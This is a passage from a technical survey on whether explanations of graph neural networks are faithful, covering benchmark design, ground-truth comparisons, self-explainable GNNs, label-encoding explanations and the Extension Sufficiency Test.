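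Prime implicants can be large as well. For "no node is isolated", they are sets of edges that touch every node, so in a graph with 1,000 nodes each one has at least 500 edges. Checking them can also take many model runs. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds and a candidate explanation has three. One run confirms that the three bonds alone keep the label, but confirming that they keep it whichever of the other 27 are present can take $2^{27}$ runs, or about 134 million. Showing that no smaller subgraph keeps the label takes only 466 runs, if subgraphs differ only in their bonds. Finding the smallest subset that guarantees a prediction is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case.

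Some models avoid most of this computation. If adding edges can never remove a positive prediction, as in the monotonic networks that correspond to Datalog rules, one run on the candidate shows whether the prediction holds no matter which other edges are added. A simple procedure then finds a prime implicant with one run per edge. It deletes the edges one at a time and puts an edge back only if the prediction disappears without it. For an ordinary GNN, the same procedure can return a subgraph whose label changes when other edges are added back.

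Even setting aside the computation needed to find them, a list of prime implicants can be a poor explanation. If the star had 50 black edges and 29 blue ones, any 30 of the black edges would be a prime implicant, and there are about 47 trillion ways to choose them, although the rule that black edges must outnumber blue ones fits on one line. Azzolin and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a GNN that selects a subgraph with a second, simpler model that can express such comparisons as rules.

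## Does recovering a known pattern show that an explanation is faithful?

According to Tortorella (2025), graph explainers are typically evaluated by comparing their explanations with answers known in advance, ideally on data with planted motifs. This comparison requires no model runs, while checking that an explanation holds regardless of which other parts of the graph are present can require millions.

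BA-Shapes, one dataset used for this test, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached, each a square with a triangular roof. A node's label indicates whether it belongs to the random graph or to the top, middle or bottom of a house. Researchers train a GNN to predict the labels, run an explainer on a node in a house and compare the explanation with that house. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin et al., 2022) counts the whole house as the correct explanation for a node in any of the three positions.

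Researchers usually make the comparison with an AUC. If the explainer returns a set of edges instead of scores, they can use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both sets by the number in either.

Both scores measure plausibility, and they are evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the house. *BAGEL* (2022) notes that it is not always clear whether the model did. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also points out a circularity, since we would not need to explain a model if we already knew how it reaches its predictions.

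### What a planted motif leaves open

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer criticised this kind of test in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2022), Agarwal, Queen and colleagues list three of the pitfalls that Faber's team described.

- Several patterns may each predict the label, and the model may have learned only one of them.
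- The GNN may be a weak predictor, in which case it probably relies on something other than the motif.
- A method that ignores the model may still find the motif. In BA-Shapes, simply marking the edges nearest to the node would find much of its house.

A model may also need only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that on the house data, a square or a triangle led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, as the whole house did. Longa and colleagues describe a similar problem in their Grid dataset, where half of the graphs contain a grid of nine nodes. The rest of each graph contains no squares, so any one of the grid's four small squares is enough to identify the label. If a model relies on only one square, a faithful explanation marks four of the nine nodes and gets an AUC of 0.72. An explanation that marks the whole grid gets an AUC of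 1, although it includes five nodes that the model did not need.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes finding the smallest motif for which the GNN being explained makes its prediction with certainty, and using that motif as the correct explanation. The correct explanation then depends on the model, as it should. But like any smallest sufficient subgraph, the motif may no longer be enough to produce the prediction when the rest of the graph is present.

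When several answers are valid, Agarwal and colleagues compare the explanation with each one and keep the best Jaccard index. For the bow tie, the valid answers are the triangles xab and xcd, so an explanation that marks only one of them scores 1. An explanation that marks both scores 0.5, because half of its edges lie outside the triangle it is compared with. An explanation that marks the edges xa, ab and dp also scores 0.5, although these edges are neither sufficient nor necessary and dp is irrelevant.

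The list of valid answers can be wrong. For MUTAG, Agarwal and colleagues accept carbon rings with either amino or nitro groups, but Tan and colleagues had rejected the amino groups after checking the original data.

### When a known answer is a fair test

A known answer can still reveal errors that a perturbation score misses. In the star task of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, the subgraphs found by exhaustive search had perfect sufficiency, and we can tell how many of the counted edges they left out only because we know the task. Correct answers are also easier to get for graphs than for other data. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* that tests on images and text are largely qualitative because correct answers are expensive to collect, whereas a program can generate a graph and its answer together.

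For the test to be fair, the following conditions should hold.

- The model labels new graphs almost perfectly.
- Nothing else in the graphs predicts the label.
- The label depends on every part of the expected pattern, and the test accepts every valid pattern.
- Methods that ignore the model score badly.

The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three benchmarks: infection, community and saturation. Longa and colleagues used a slightly simplified version of the infection benchmark. Their version has 1,000 nodes joined by random one-way edges, and 50 nodes chosen at random are infected. A node gets label 0 if it is infected, label 1 if a path of one or two edges leads to it from an infected node, and label 2 otherwise. For label 1, any such path is a correct explanation. For label 2, the correct explanation is every path of up to two edges that leads to the node, because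 ruling out an infection requires checking them all.

This design meets the second condition well. The infected nodes are chosen at random, so the shape of the graph reveals little about where they are, and an accurate model has to use the infection marks. The first condition is harder to satisfy. In experiments by Longa and colleagues, GraphSAGE labelled 99.5% of the test nodes correctly, but the GCN and the GIN labelled only 95.0% correctly. Infected nodes make up 5% of the graph, so a model could reach 95% while mislabelling all of them.

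Pairs of nearly identical graphs give more direct evidence about what a model uses. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* creates negative examples by generating a graph with planted triangles or pentagons and deleting one random edge from each of these motifs. If a model labels both the original and the edited copy correctly, its answer must depend on at least one of the deleted edges, since nothing else changed. Showing that the model also uses the motif's other edges would require repeating the test with different deletions. Few evaluations do this, and most infer what the model uses from its accuracy alone.

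### GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI, a software library that includes a synthetic graph generator called ShapeGGen. They designed ShapeGGen to avoid the three pitfalls. It lets users vary the size of the graphs, the motif, the share of node features that carry information, and how similar linked nodes are.

They tested eight explainers on three-layer GINs and GCNs, and kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features as the explanation. They measured the Jaccard index and unfaithfulness, the score based on the KL divergence. On the ShapeGGen datasets, SubgraphX was on average 146% more accurate than the other methods and 65% less unfaithful. PGExplainer was the most stable, meaning its explanations changed least under small input changes that left the model's behaviour the same.

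Unfaithfulness was 60% lower when the expected answer was a triangle than when it was a house, which is a larger motif. This may be a weakness of the explainers, as Agarwal and colleagues conclude, but selecting a fixed 25% of the input can also be too little to cover the house. For node features, the best method was only 0.001 better than a random explanation.

ShapeGGen controls how the labels arise, but training determines how the model predicts them. Two accurate models can rely on different evidence in the same graph, yet their explanations would be compared with the same expected answer. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this comparison is incorrect when the model uses a different reason from the expected one. The unfaithfulness score helps because it uses the model's own output, but it reintroduces the problem of unusual inputs.

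### Rankings that change with the architecture

*GraphFramEx* (2022) is a framework for evaluating explainers of node classifiers. It measures whether explanations agree with known answers and whether they are necessary and sufficient, and it introduced the characterization score. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026), GraphFramEx's perturbation measures do not account for unusual inputs, and it compares explainers but not models. A ranking of explainers on one model may not hold for another.

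Longa and colleagues tested this with twelve explainers, eight architectures and six datasets. The table shows some of their results for the Grid dataset, as AUCs measured against the nodes of the grid. RGExplainer uses reinforcement learning to build a subgraph step by step.

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Cheb | Set2Set | MinCutPool | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGExplainer | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.685 | 0.089 | not available | 0.998 |
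| PGExplainer | 0.407 | 0.295 | 0.935 | 0.703 | 0.771 | not available |
| SubgraphX | 0.648 | 0.698 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.698 | 0.858 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.327 | not available | 0.449 | 0.813 | 0.667 |

Each of these four explainers scored best for at least one architecture. RGExplainer scored best for three architectures but far worse than random for Set2Set. The GCN and Set2Set use the same message-passing layers and differ only in how they pool nodes into a graph representation, so pooling alone can change which explainer looks best.

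An AUC of 0.089 means that RGExplainer almost always scored the grid's nodes below the others. The cause could be a fault in the explainer or a model that relies on something besides the grid. Longa and colleagues also measured fidelity, the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, which helps to tell these apart. For Set2Set on graphs that contain a grid, RGExplainer had a fidelity of 0.13 and SubgraphX had 0.64. SubgraphX therefore found both the grid and nodes that affected the model, while RGExplainer found neither, which points to a fault in RGExplainer.

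Averaged over architectures, SubgraphX ranked highest for graph classification on both plausibility and fidelity, and GNNExplainer ranked highest for node classification. In graph classification, the GCN was the easiest architecture to explain and the GIN was the hardest, but in node classification the GIN had the highest fidelity. Longa and colleagues could not fully explain these differences, but they suspect that GCNs have an advantage in graph classification because researchers developed most explainers on them.

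The overall rankings warrant some caution. For each combination of model and explainer, Longa and colleagues kept only the best-scoring class, which hides failures on the other classes. They meant to exclude models with less than 95% training accuracy, and this threshold removed GraphSAGE and GAT from three of the four graph-classification datasets. But the Grid comparison includes MinCutPool, which had 92% training accuracy on that dataset.

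### When the model does not recognise the answer

In Stars, another dataset from the same study, each graph consists of a random part with one to four stars attached. The classes are one star, two stars, and three or four stars. All the models that Longa and colleagues analysed had a training accuracy of about 99%. They gave these models the expected explanations alone, as graphs of one, two, three or four separate stars. Every model put all four graphs in the class for three or four stars.

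The models evidently did not respond to the stars alone in the way the labels suggest. They may also use the random part of the graph, or the bare stars may be too unlike the training graphs. A single star has 16 nodes, while the training graphs had at least 30, and these models add up all node representations, so the number of nodes directly affects the result. The experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but in either case an explainer that recovers the stars perfectly would do badly on sufficiency.

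The problem is clearer in the Grid-House dataset, where a graph is positive if it contains both a grid and a house, and negative if it contains only one of them. For negative graphs, Longa and colleagues count the grid or house that is present as the correct explanation. With the Cheb model, PGExplainer found that pattern almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but its fidelity was only 0.09. For positive graphs, the AUC was 0.89 and the fidelity was 0.79.

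The rule itself would produce this low fidelity. If a graph has a grid and no house, deleting the grid leaves the answer negative, so the grid isn't necessary. The answer is negative because the house is missing, and no subgraph of the input can contain that absence. Longa and colleagues call such models lazy, because they learn what identifies one class and treat the other as the default, and advise against extracting explanations for the default class.

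They also recommend comparing plausibility with fidelity, because a large gap between the two suggests that the model learned something other than the expected pattern. But the gap can also come from unusual inputs, as in Stars, and a small gap does not prove much unless it holds across datasets. Tan and colleagues found that their combined PN and PS score ranked explainers in much the same order as known answers did on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and their filtered molecules. They concluded that the score can replace known answers where none exist. However, Longa and colleagues found no clear relationship between plausibility and fidelity for two of the three house positions in BA-Shapes.

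Unlike Tan and colleagues, Longa and colleagues pooled results from several architectures and, for node classification, measured only sufficiency, which favours large explanations. The agreement Tan and colleagues found may therefore hold for necessity and sufficiency together without extending to data where the answer is a default or the model learned a different pattern.

### Training a new model on the explanation

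*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026) judges an explainer by whether its explanations help a new model generalise. The idea is that a pattern that causes the label should keep predicting it when other properties of the graphs change. The paper's Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) takes five steps to compute.

1. Train an ordinary GNN on graphs with a limited range of some property, such as molecular weight.
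2. Run the explainer on it and find the connected subgraph that the explanations contain most often.
3. Mark every occurrence of this subgraph in the positive training graphs.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of unmarked nodes, so that it learns to rely on the marked ones.
5. Test both GNNs on graphs outside the original range.

With $P$ for balanced accuracy on those graphs, the score is

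$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

The experiment involved 11,200 models across four datasets, four architectures and eight explainers. When the known answers guided the training of a GAT, the score was positive in all 32 reported cases, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58. But each score is the highest of three results on different test ranges. If the guidance had no effect and the three results were independent noise, the highest would still be positive seven times in eight. Training a GIN with the known answers as guidance lowered accuracy in two of the four ranges for one set of molecules.

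The results for explainers also depend on the second and third steps. On the triangle data, most explainers scored exactly zero because their most common subgraph was a path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout the graphs, so the procedure marked every node and left nothing to penalise. This made guided training the same as ordinary training, so their zero scores give no information about the individual explanations.

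Even with a better extraction step, EGS would not measure faithfulness. Suppose a model identifies mutagens by a group of atoms that is common in one laboratory's samples but has nothing to do with mutations. A faithful explanation would mark that group. The explainer would then get a low score, because a new model trained to rely on that group would fail on molecules from other laboratories. A method that ignored the model and marked the patterns known to chemists would get a high score. EGS can help a chemist decide which pattern to trust, but an auditor checking what a model did needs a different test.

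### Comparing explanations across models

Most perturbation scores are meaningful for comparing explainers of a single model. Different models have different output scales and decision boundaries, so the same drop in output may not mean the same thing for each. AIM, a May 2026 framework by Proszewska and Siddharth, addresses this limitation. It converts every explanation to a subgraph using a common threshold, then applies ten measures.

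| What AIM measures | Does it test faithfulness? |
|---|---|
| Agreement with known answers, for single predictions and for the model as a whole | Only if the model uses the expected pattern |
| Sufficiency and necessity | Yes, for the changes tested |
| Robustness to small changes in nodes or edges | No, it tests stability |
| Consistency across conditions such as random starting values | No, it tests stability |
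| Whether changes to the model's general patterns also appear in explanations of single predictions | Partly, it tests whether the two kinds of explanation agree |

The last row covers two of AIM's three measures for model-level explanations, which describe patterns learned from the whole dataset. Proszewska and Siddharth developed these measures mainly for networks that compare a graph with learned patterns, and used the results to design a new version of one of these networks.

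AIM leaves out sparsity, the share of the graph that an explanation omits, because favouring short explanations can remove features that matter. Its stability measures have a similar weakness, since a method that always returned the irrelevant edge dp would be perfectly consistent, while one that returned xab for the bow tie in one run and xcd in the next would lose points even though both triangles are sufficient.

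## Are models that explain themselves faithful by design?

An ordinary GNN has access to the whole graph, so it may have used something else even when an explanation matches a known pattern. A self-explainable GNN is designed to rule this out. It selects a subgraph, then predicts the label from that subgraph alone, so the subgraph is also the explanation. Researchers have proposed such models for drug discovery, health forecasts and the analysis of power grids, where a wrong explanation could be harmful.

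### A selector and a classifier

A self-explainable GNN has two parts, which usually train together. The selector $e$ is a GNN that gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1. The classifier $g$ is a second GNN that receives the selected subgraph, so the whole model computes

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

A common example is GSAT, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2022. With $p_u$ for the score of node $u$, its training minimises

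$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \sum_u \Big[\, p_u \log\frac{p_u}{r} + (1 - p_u)\log\frac{1 - p_u}{1 - r} \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalizes each node's score for its distance from a neutral value $r$. If $r$ is 0.7, the penalty is 0 for a score of 0.7, 0.36 for a score of 1 and 1.20 for a score of 0. During training, GSAT keeps each part of the graph with a probability equal to its score. The classifier can rely only on parts with scores close to 1, since the others are repeatedly dropped. The penalty ensures that the selector gives high scores only where they improve the predictions.

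Two other models limit the explanation more directly. SMGNN penalises the average score, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph, choosing the parts with the highest scores.

The case for this design is that the explanation cannot omit anything the classifier used, because the classifier receives only the explanation. The design also needs no surrogate and no separate search for each prediction. Subgraphs are less unusual inputs for this classifier than for an ordinary GNN, because it was trained on them. The theorem that only the whole graph is strictly faithful for an injective GNN does not apply here, and Azzolin and colleagues show that a self-explainable GNN can in principle have small, strictly faithful explanations.

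But the selector still has access to the whole graph. A change outside the explanation cannot affect the classifier directly, but it can change which subgraph the selector picks, and therefore the prediction.

### Early comparisons with random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested four models on two molecular and two synthetic datasets in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* One model, GISST, selects a subgraph using a sparsity penalty. The other three (ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN) compare the input with prototypes, which are typical patterns learned for each class. For every explanation, the researchers also scored a random subgraph of the same size.

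They excluded ProtGNN on the synthetic data because it predicted poorly there, which left 14 combinations of model and dataset. The random subgraph was at least as good as the model's own explanation in five of the 14 on unfaithfulness, three on Fid- and seven on Fid+. The worst case was a version of PIGNN that classified every graph in BA-2Motifs correctly. Deleting its explanation changed whether the answer was correct for 1% of graphs, while deleting a random subgraph did so for 50%.

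Many of the other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the measures have the usual problem of testing models on unusual inputs. For the same version of PIGNN, the model's own explanations and random subgraphs scored identically on all three measures on one synthetic dataset. The model may have given a default answer to any incomplete graph, in which case the scores are not evidence about the explanations. The comparison still shows why a score needs a baseline, since ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both had a perfect unfaithfulness of 0.00 on MUTAG.

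Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose this faithfulness when they translate a prototype into nodes and edges. That would not explain the results for GISST, which selects a subgraph directly but did worse than random on all three measures for one set of molecules.

### Four leaks

In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues identified four ways a model's architecture can let information outside the explanation reach the classifier.

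- Soft scores: if an irrelevant node has a score of 0.7 instead of 0, the classifier still receives a weakened version of its features.
- Processed features: some models pass the selector's node representations to the classifier instead of the raw features. These representations already contain information from neighbours outside the explanation.
- Whole-graph readout: if the classifier pools all nodes equally, those outside the explanation contribute to the result.
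- Non-local aggregation: some GNNs add a virtual node connected to every other node, which lets any two nodes exchange information.

Every popular model they examined had at least one of the four leaks. They repaired the leaks one at a time and measured accuracy and faithfulness, using the harmonic mean of their converted sufficiency and necessity scores for faithfulness. For each repair, the table shows one case where it helped and one where it did harm. BBBP and LBAPcore are sets of molecules, and CMNIST contains graphs made from coloured images of digits. The LECI and CIGA results are for a kind of graph that was not in the training data.

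| Repair | Model and data | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of exactly zero | RAGE, BBBP | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| Scores of exactly zero | GSAT, Motif2 | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| Raw features | CIGA, Motif2 | 46 → 53 | 38 → 49 |
| Raw features | CIGA, LBAPcore | 69 → 49 | 33 → 3 |
| Readout weighted by the scores | LECI, CMNIST | 26 → 58 | 48 → 58 |
| Readout weighted by the scores | CIGA, LBAPcore | 69 → 59 | 33 → 9 |
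| Local aggregation only | LECI, CMNIST | 26 → 46 | 48 → 57 |
| Local aggregation only | LECI, LBAPcore | 71 → 69 | 43 → 31 |

The readout repair was the most reliable. It improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four, excluding LBAPcore and SST2, a set of sentences. On those two datasets, the explanations tended to score all parts of the graph nearly equally, and an ordinary GIN was about as accurate as the self-explainable models. Their labels probably don't depend on a small part of the graph, so closing a leak forces the model to discard information it needs.

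GSAT's accuracy collapsed for a different reason. It fell to around 50% even on the training data, so the model never learned the task. Gradient descent has trouble with scores of exactly zero, for which Azzolin and colleagues recommend more advanced training techniques. The result is therefore evidence of how hard such models are to train, but not much evidence of how faithful a well-trained one would be.

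Azzolin and colleagues also point out that closing every leak would not be enough. If an irrelevant change to the graph makes the selector choose a different subgraph, the prediction can change even if the classifier uses only the subgraph it receives.

### Explanations that encode the label

The selector can cause a more serious failure. Azzolin and colleagues demonstrated it in 2026 with RBGV, a dataset of graphs whose nodes are red, blue, green or violet. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, linked at random, and is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. It also has exactly one green node and one violet node, neither with any links.

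The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they carry no information about the label. A model can still classify every graph correctly while giving only these nodes as explanations.

1. The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier answers "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

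The selector computes the label itself and encodes it in its choice of node. The classifier needs only that node, so it could meet all four architectural requirements. The explanation is accurate in the narrow sense that the classifier used the violet node, but a user who asks why the graph is positive learns nothing about the red and blue nodes. The encoding is also arbitrary, since swapping the two colours in both steps gives an equally accurate model with the opposite explanations.

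The training objective strongly favours this misleading explanation over one that marks every red and blue node, even though both allow perfect predictions. For GSAT on this dataset, Azzolin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so each node with a score of 1 adds 0.12 to the loss. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, marking all 50 would add 6.0, while marking only the green node adds 0.12.

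Their theorem generalises the example. Suppose there is a set of nodes $z_y$, one for each label $y$, and every graph contains all of them. With $\phi(G)$ for the true label, the model

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three other self-explainable GNNs. The theorem rests on three assumptions.

- The graph fully determines the label.
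- The selector is certain, so each score is either 1 or the model's value for "irrelevant", which is 0 for SMGNN and $r$ for GSAT.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

The selector must also be powerful enough to work out the label by itself. Given these conditions, the proof for GSAT is short. The classification loss is zero, nodes with a score of $r$ add nothing to the loss, and every explanation must have at least one node with a score of 1.

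Many datasets have something like a node that occurs in every graph, such as punctuation in sentences or background pixels in images. The theorem also extends to subgraphs that occur in only some of the graphs. If every graph contains an uninformative subgraph reserved for its label, and these subgraphs are no larger than the true reasons, encoding the label in them gives a loss at least as low as marking the true reasons.

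Both results show that a misleading solution can be optimal, but not that training will find it. Other solutions can be equally good, such as marking a single red node in negative graphs and a single blue one in positive graphs. The theorem does not cover DIR because DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph.

Azzolin and colleagues also show that a provider who controls the training can plant such explanations deliberately.

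### Testing with nodes and edges removed together

Most of the older faithfulness measures can miss label-encoding explanations. Suppose the explanation for a negative graph is the green node. If the model receives only this node, the count of red and blue nodes is tied at zero and the answer stays negative, so Fid- is perfect. If the green node is deleted, the classifier no longer receives its code and becomes uncertain, so the explanation also looks necessary. Deleting edges, as robust fidelity does, changes nothing because the model only counts nodes. A test that replaces the complement with one from another graph also misses the problem if both graphs have the same label, because the majority colour stays the same.

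Azzolin and colleagues therefore proposed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

EST considers every graph that contains the explanation and lies inside the input, and reports the largest change in the model's output. The whole model, including the selector, runs again on each graph. There are far too many graphs to test them all, so the practical version draws 50 at random. Each draw keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for each remaining edge outside it. The auditor rejects the explanation if any draw changes the predicted label or makes the model very uncertain. If the full test finds no change of label, the explanation contains a prime implicant.

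Azzolin and colleagues compared the tests on explanations they knew to be unfaithful, from three models (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets. MNISTsp contains graphs made from images of handwritten digits, and SST2P is a version of SST2 with a comma and a full stop in every graph. The table shows the percentage of these unfaithful explanations that each test rejected, as a range across the three models, so higher is better.

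| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapped complement | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only test in the table that never fails badly, but it still misses about half of the unfaithful explanations on two datasets. On RBGV, this is probably because it chooses which nodes to delete at random. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, a draw leaves more blue nodes than red about 6% of the time, so 50 draws will almost certainly include such a reversal. With 70 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance per draw is far below one in a million, even though deleting only red nodes would easily reverse the majority. With up to 1,000 draws, the rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%.

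A test that rejected everything would get a perfect score in this table, so Azzolin and colleagues also checked explanations that contained everything relevant, such as all the red nodes of a negative graph. EST rejected 1% of these on RBGV and 1% to 7% on MNISTsp. The test with swapped complements rejected 35% to 93%, so its high rates in the table are partly due to its tendency to reject even complete explanations.

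EST's designers acknowledge two limitations. First, unusual inputs can cause false alarms, which an auditor without access to the model or the data cannot recognise. The designers accept this because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. Second, EST cannot detect redundancy, so an explanation that marks the whole graph always passes. Adding a necessity test would not expose the encoded labels either, because the classifier does depend on the node that carries the code.

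### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same models with their usual objectives. The table omits two combinations in which DIR did not learn the task well.

| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid- (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100 | 59 | 12 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98 | 70 | 28 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99 | 87 | 54 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95 | 2 | 1 |
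| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87 | 99.5 | 69 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81 | 65 | 51 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 78 | 75 | 62 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 83 | 50 | 38 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83 | 4 | 2 |

The clearest failure is SMGNN on MNISTsp. It recognised 87% of the digits, but its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of them. Background pixels alone could not support such accuracy, so the selector must have used the digit without including it in the explanation. On the same images, GSAT marked the digit, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. SMGNN also did well on SST2P, where it consistently marked emotional words. The same architecture can therefore give good explanations on one dataset and useless ones on another, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

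A zero in the EST column isn't always good news. GSAT passed every test on SST2P because it returned the entire sentence.

In one run on RBGV, GSAT typically marked one red node in a negative graph and one blue node in a positive graph. These explanations look much more sensible than a green or violet node, but they still don't show that the model has to count all the nodes. EST rejected 59% of these explanations, Fid- rejected about 1%, and robust Fid- rejected none.

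These rates probably overstate how often the problem arises in practice, because Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favour small explanations. For SMGNN on MNISTsp, they made the size penalty 100 times stronger than in their standard setup. For DIR on RBGV, they reduced the selected share from 50% to 1%, and accuracy fell by only about two points because the model could put the label into the tiny subgraph that remained.

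Some of the rejections on MUTAG may also be false alarms. A bond between two atoms outside the explanation has only a one in eight chance of surviving each draw, so EST often tests badly broken molecules. The check with good explanations did not include molecules. However, the examples Azzolin and colleagues inspected support the rejections, because the models highlighted individual atoms that reveal little about the class rather than recognisable chemical groups.

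One possible remedy comes from models that select words from a text. A second predictor is trained to predict the label from everything the selector left out, and training penalizes the selector when this predictor succeeds. On RBGV, the second predictor could count the red and blue nodes, so selecting only the violet node would no longer be a good solution. Azzolin and colleagues warn that this penalty encourages the selector to include redundant material, and they report that DIR, which uses a similar mechanism, still produced explanations made of green and violet nodes.

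### Explanations that change on a second pass

Another way to check a self-explainable GNN is to give it its own explanation as input. If the explanation contains what the model needs, the selector should choose the same subgraph again. Earlier work found that it often does not, a problem known as self-inconsistency. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*.

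Like PGExplainer, the selector computes an edge's score from the representations of the two nodes it joins. On the second pass, many of the surrounding edges are weaker, which changes these representations and therefore the scores. Tai and colleagues noticed that in BA-2Motifs the scores changed mainly for some of the edges outside the planted motif. They suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal that they are important or unimportant, while the remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

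To test this, they measured whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of neighbouring edges did. With a weak size penalty, the correlation was higher for edges outside the motif than for those inside. As the penalty grew, the motif's edges became more sensitive too, and at the strongest setting their correlation exceeded that of the other edges. By then, accuracy had fallen from at least 95% to 81%. The result fits the hypothesis but comes from one model on one dataset. Neighbouring edges also share a node, so their scores would tend to change together anyway.

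Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the explanation. If an edge has the score $m^{(1)}$ on the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and a relevant one from 0.8 to 0.75. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.76, so the relevant edge now ranks higher. The correction adds only 4% to 6% to the running time.

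In tests with four models on four datasets, the AUC against known answers rose in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points. Many gains were tiny, such as from 99.01 to 99.11 for GSAT on a set of mutagenic molecules. Fid- improved in some cases and worsened in others. Tai and colleagues attribute these mixed results to unusual inputs and to the advantage redundant explanations have on this measure. The evidence is therefore stronger for plausibility than for faithfulness, although they say earlier work checked that the known answers match how these models decide.

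The corrected scores also don't show what the classifier received if it made its prediction from the original ones. Tai and colleagues can run the classifier on the corrected scores and briefly retrain it on them. This raised accuracy by up to 8 points, but the explanation then describes a slightly different model.

Consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. In the RBGV example, a selector that receives only the green node finds a tie and returns the green node again, so the explanation is consistent even though it doesn't show the reason for the prediction.

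The size penalty can be too weak or too strong. Tai and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a weak penalty leaves redundant edges in the explanation, while the results for SMGNN and DIR show that a strong one can lead the model to encode the label in irrelevant nodes. Nobody has a general way to find a safe setting, and validation accuracy is a poor guide because it can stay high at both extremes.

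### Patterns for whole classes and rules beside subgraphs

Some models explain whole classes instead of individual predictions. In 2025, *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* introduced GraphOracle, which learns a set of subgraphs for each class together with the classifier. The paper reports that earlier prototype models, including ProtGNN, do not explain whole classes effectively when tested by masking subgraphs. An auditor can check a short list of subgraphs more easily than thousands of separate explanations. However, masking alone would not expose an encoded label, since removing the violet node changes the prediction.

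Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues proposed Dual-Channel GNNs to handle reasons that a subgraph expresses poorly, such as one colour outnumbering another. The design pairs a self-explainable GNN with a simple model whose rules people can read, and learns how to combine the two during training. For RBGV, the simple model could add 1 for each blue node, subtract 1 for each red node and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. That rule fully explains the prediction, and the selector no longer has to convey the label through a subgraph.

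They report that even a basic version recovers short rules and predicts at least as well as common self-explainable GNNs. But unlike rules extracted from a monotonic GNN, these rules are not guaranteed to be faithful. The rule explains the prediction only to the extent that the model relies on that channel. When a prediction depends on the other channel, the selector can still encode the label in the subgraphs it picks, so an auditor still has to test them.
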